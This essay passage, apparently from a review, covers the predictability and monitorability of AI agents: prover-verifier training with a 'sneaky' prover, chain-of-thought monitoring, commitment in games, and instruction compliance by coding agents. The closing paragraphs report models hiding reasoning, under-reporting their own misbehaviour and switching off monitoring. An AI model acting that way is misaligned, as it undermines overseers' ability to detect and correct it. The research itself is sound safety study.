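An engine that suits one weak partner may not suit another of equal strength. When Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with a version of Stockfish weakened to the same level, the scores of Expector and Attuned fell to 44 percent. How much an engine gives up to be predictable therefore depends on the particular observer, not just the observer's skill. Expector did better with networks that imitate 23 individual people, scoring a median of 53.3 percent, but the researchers did not test it with the people themselves.

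### Solutions that a weaker reader can check

For language models, researchers have mostly measured whether a weaker reader can check a solution after the model has written it, which is easier than predicting the solution. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this legibility in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, though the word means something different in robotics. They trained models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems by repeating three steps.

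1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the main experiment it had about a thousandth of the large model's training compute.
2. The large model practises two roles. In the "helpful" role, training rewards correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it rewards convincing solutions that are wrong.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round.

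Kirchner and colleagues also trained the large model for correct answers alone. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to check each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did with less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). When the large model was trained with a verifier instead, people could check its solutions as accurately as they could at the start, but it gained only half as much accuracy as it did when trained for correct answers alone. Kim and Lee's *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) gives the model's accuracy as 60 percent with the verifier and 80 percent without it, so keeping the solutions legible lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

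The loss in performance also depended on how weak the verifier was. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the large model's compute, training became unstable and produced weak models whose output was also hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too limited to check the work at all.

They also suspected that their method exaggerated the loss in accuracy, because the model had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. Kim and Lee, who used much smaller models, separated these tasks. They trained one model to solve problems and another, the translator, to rewrite the solutions for a weak verifier without changing the answers.

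| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Trained only to solve | 57.0% |
| One model trained to solve and be checkable | 22.3% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |

The translator removed almost all of the loss in performance. But Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check, and the single model may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its solution. A readable proof also needn't describe how the solver found the answer, so it may do little to help predict what the solver will do next.

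Other recent work concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheats on a task. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match the capability of a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, though it uses more computation.

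In some tests, models became easier to read or monitor with only a small loss in performance or brevity. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward for reasoning in a single language, which made a model's output more readable. Its mathematics results stayed about the same and its coding results fell slightly. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to reason more briefly, which lowered its monitorability score on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. They then trained it to write reasoning that carried more information about its output. This recovered 56 percent of the lost monitorability while keeping 80 percent of the saving in tokens. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24 percent and kept 73 percent.

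A more capable model isn't always harder to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports a weak link between capability and monitorability, which was positive for some models and subjects and negative for others. None of the monitors in the paper had to predict the model's next token, so the minimum requirement for exact prediction doesn't apply to them.

### Announcing the move

An agent can also become predictable without losing points by announcing its moves. If the agent in the example with three moves announces that it will play A, the observer can forecast A correctly and the agent still gets 10 points. This is consistent with the minimum loss, which applies only when the observer forecasts unaided. The observer can also play A and get 10 while the announcements continue, but it goes back to playing B when they stop.

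In a contest, how much announcing a move hurts a player depends on how early the announcement comes. A chess player loses almost nothing by naming a move just before playing it, but naming the next five moves would give the opponent time to prepare. In matching pennies, where the best strategy is to choose at random, a player who truthfully announces one move loses that round.

An announcement is useful only if the agent keeps to it. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring a language model's description of itself by how well an outsider can use it to predict the model's behaviour. Its example is a model that says it refuses requests containing the word "bomb" and no others. If that is true, anyone can predict the refusals, but the rule is poor because it blocks harmless questions and lets dangerous ones through. Making a simple announcement true can therefore require the agent to adopt a worse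 policy.

A model's explanations of its behaviour do not always help others predict it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations helped five other models predict how it would respond to a different prompt. The explanations did not improve the predictions. After the model was trained to explain itself, its explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

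Agents don't reliably follow plans either. *From Plan to Action* (2026) gave programming agents a plan for fixing software faults and measured how closely they followed it. Compliance varied, and averaged 13 percent lower on the harder of two sets of problems. Being predictable didn't hurt performance here, since following the plan helped every agent solve more problems, but the agents still departed from it.

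### Predictable limits and outcomes

An agent can promise to stay within certain limits instead of revealing its moves. The loss from a limit is the value of the best policy minus the value of the best policy that respects the limit. In the example, the agent loses nothing by promising never to play C and 3 points by promising never to play A. The agent can also make a promise about the outcome. If it guarantees at least 7 points, it can still play A, and the observer can rely on the result without knowing the move.

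Limits are useful only if the agent respects them. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined software projects whose developers had written instructions for coding agents. Across the 2,053 instructions that the researchers could check against the agents' work, compliance averaged 59.8 percent. Agents followed most instructions either nearly always or almost never. An agent's record on a particular instruction is therefore a much better predictor of its compliance than the overall average.

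### When being foreseen is an advantage

If other agents would behave the same way whether or not they could predict the agent, being predictable can't make it better off, because it was always free to choose a predictable policy. But if they respond to their predictions, being predictable can make the agent better off. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Fontaine (2024) counts among the most influential analysts of commitment, wrote about this in the game of chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. The table gives the row driver's payoff first.

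| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Go straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The game has two equilibria without randomising, in each of which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In a third equilibrium, each driver goes straight with a probability of one in ten and loses 0.1 on average. If one driver removes the steering wheel in full view of the other, the other driver knows that this car will go straight and does best to swerve. The committed driver then gets 1, which is 1.1 more than the average in the random equilibrium. Athenarium's *The Game of Chicken* quotes Schelling's remark that the game "virtually disappears if there is no uncertainty".

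In a game of chicken, even a novice can commit to driving straight by removing the steering wheel. The other driver then predicts the committed driver's path perfectly but still does worse, because only the other driver can swerve to avoid a crash. Anyone who made the same commitment would have got the same result, regardless of skill.

Predictability can also help agents that share a goal. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) tested predictable and legible motion in a physical human-robot collaboration task. Such motion improved the team's performance, and people trusted the robot more and found it more comfortable to work with.

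### Can the agent take it back?

An agent that chooses to be predictable can stop, which is a serious objection to relying on its predictability. An agent that plays B to suit an observer can still play A. In the example with ten rounds, an observer who has made nine correct forecasts cannot tell from the record whether the agent always does what people expect or is saving its surprise for the round worth 3 points.

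Removing the steering wheel works because the driver can't put it back in time. *Strategic moves and commitment* requires a commitment to be observable and irreversible. Hamade and colleagues' engines differ in how easily they could return to stronger play. Expector consults Leela to evaluate positions, so a programmer could recover much of Leela's strength by removing the step that allows for weak partners. Training changed Attuned's network, so recovering its former strength would take more training or a copy of the old network.

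To count against the objection, evidence has to show that the agent can't become unpredictable or that it stays predictable even when it would gain from being unpredictable. For example, testers could try hard to bring back the surprising behaviour and fail. Or an observer's forecasts could stay accurate when a surprise would benefit the agent greatly and the agent has no sign that anyone is testing it. A long record of correct forecasts when little was at stake would be much weaker evidence.

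Some evidence suggests that current language models have trouble deliberately making their reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI found that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, even when told they are being monitored. Larger models have more control, but it declines with longer reasoning and further training. People could still lose access to a model's reasoning even if the model isn't deliberately hiding it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that models that reason in internal numbers instead of words would leave less for people to read.

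Evidence about what models choose to do is less encouraging. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gave models tools for reporting their own misbehaviour to a monitor. On average, they reported about 16 percent of the cases they should have, mostly minor ones and no severe ones. Stronger instructions to use the tools led to more reports, but still none of severe misbehaviour. Models less willing to report themselves also switched off monitoring more often.
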